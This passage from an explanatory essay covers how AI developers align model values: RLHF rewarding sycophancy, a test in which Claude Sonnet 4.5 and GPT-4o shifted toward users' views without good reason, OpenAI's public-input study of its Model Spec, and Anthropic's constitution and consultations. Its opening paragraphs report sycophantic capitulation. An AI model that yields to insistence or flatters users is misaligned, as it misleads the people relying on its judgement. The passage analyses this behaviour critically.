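RLHF can make the problem worse. A user who is annoyed that a chatbot disagrees will often prefer a reply that gives way, and the reward model learns to favour such replies. Vishwarupe and colleagues would like chatbots instead to admit that a view is one among several, point out when it conflicts with other reasonable views, and change position only for a reason, such as new evidence, and not because the user insists. In their small test on contested questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to move towards the user's view and rarely gave a good reason. Both developers have since released newer models.

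The objection is strongest when a user wants advice. In the earlier example of a user torn between a job abroad and their parents' wishes, a reward model conditioned on independence scores the response that recommends the job higher. That response can follow the user's value and still mention what their parents might lose if the user moves. A reward model that penalized any mention of the parents would train the model to flatter the user.

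It has much less force when a user asks a system to apply a value rather than assess it. Someone who asks for recipes that respect a religious fast doesn't need to hear the case against fasting, and hiding crude jokes from a person who dislikes them isn't flattery. Requests that mix the two are harder, such as asking for a summary of the news "from a conservative point of view". OpenAI's requirement of an explicit instruction helps here, because the user at least knows the summary takes a side.

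Halpern and colleagues propose a different safeguard, keeping the ensemble small. With only a few reward functions to choose from, nobody gets a model built entirely around their own opinions. But a user could still pick the most agreeable of the few, and a small ensemble may contain nothing that suits a minority. There is also no neutral way to enforce Vishwarupe and colleagues' proposed standard. Somebody has to decide which reasons for changing position are good, and they acknowledge that people with different values will disagree about that too.

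### How OpenAI and Anthropic have used public input

Most users never declare a value, so what they see depends largely on defaults that a company wrote. In 2025, OpenAI compared its Model Spec with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Spec.

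The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is an average, so it doesn't show whether the disagreements were spread evenly or came mainly from certain groups. The ranking model was also trained on human preference data, so it may sometimes have agreed with people for reasons that have little to do with the Spec.

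Researchers and a reasoning model each turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI looked for preferences that participants shared and left disagreement among participants for future research, so a minority view could disappear from this process much as it does from a majority label. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether they approved of the final proposals. It says that changes to the highest-ranking rules are the least likely to be adopted, so the public has the least influence over the rules that no user can override.

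OpenAI has good reasons not to adopt such results automatically. The participants judged each prompt in isolation, without considering risks that appear only at scale, and all of them could read English. The company suggests it might one day offer several sets of defaults that reflect different values, which would fit the finding that no single set satisfies everybody.

Anthropic has relied more on invited experts and communities. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, a long description of the values and behaviour it wants from its model Claude. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the document as a crucial part of training. Carlsmith, who helped write it but was speaking personally, considers its use in creating and grading training data more important than its use as an instruction (*Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, 2026). Publishing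 the constitution also lets outsiders tell whether a behaviour is intended or a mistake.

The document favours general principles. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand the reasons for a rule to exercise good judgement in new situations. But broad principles leave more to the model's interpretation, much as annotators given only a short definition of hate speech fell back on their own views. OpenAI, whose Spec combines principles with specific rules and examples, argues that people can't debate where the limits should be if the only instruction is to "be helpful and safe".

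Willison (2026) noticed that two of the 15 outside reviewers named in the constitution were Catholic clergy. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) reports later discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes the discussions will influence the constitution, Claude's training and the behaviours it tests, and says it doesn't want to align Claude with any one tradition. Such meetings can bring out reasons that a ranking of four responses would miss, but attendees may not speak for everyone in their tradition.

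Critics doubt that outsiders have much influence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026) reports scepticism among advocates of AI regulation about a meeting between religious groups and companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. In an article excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Yuval Shany and co-authors argue that Anthropic should have produced a version of the constitution that the public could easily read. Lawfare raises the question of whether people outside Anthropic will ever have real authority to amend it. The answer is clearer at OpenAI, where anyone in the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, the public can send comments, and staff from across the company approve the final text.
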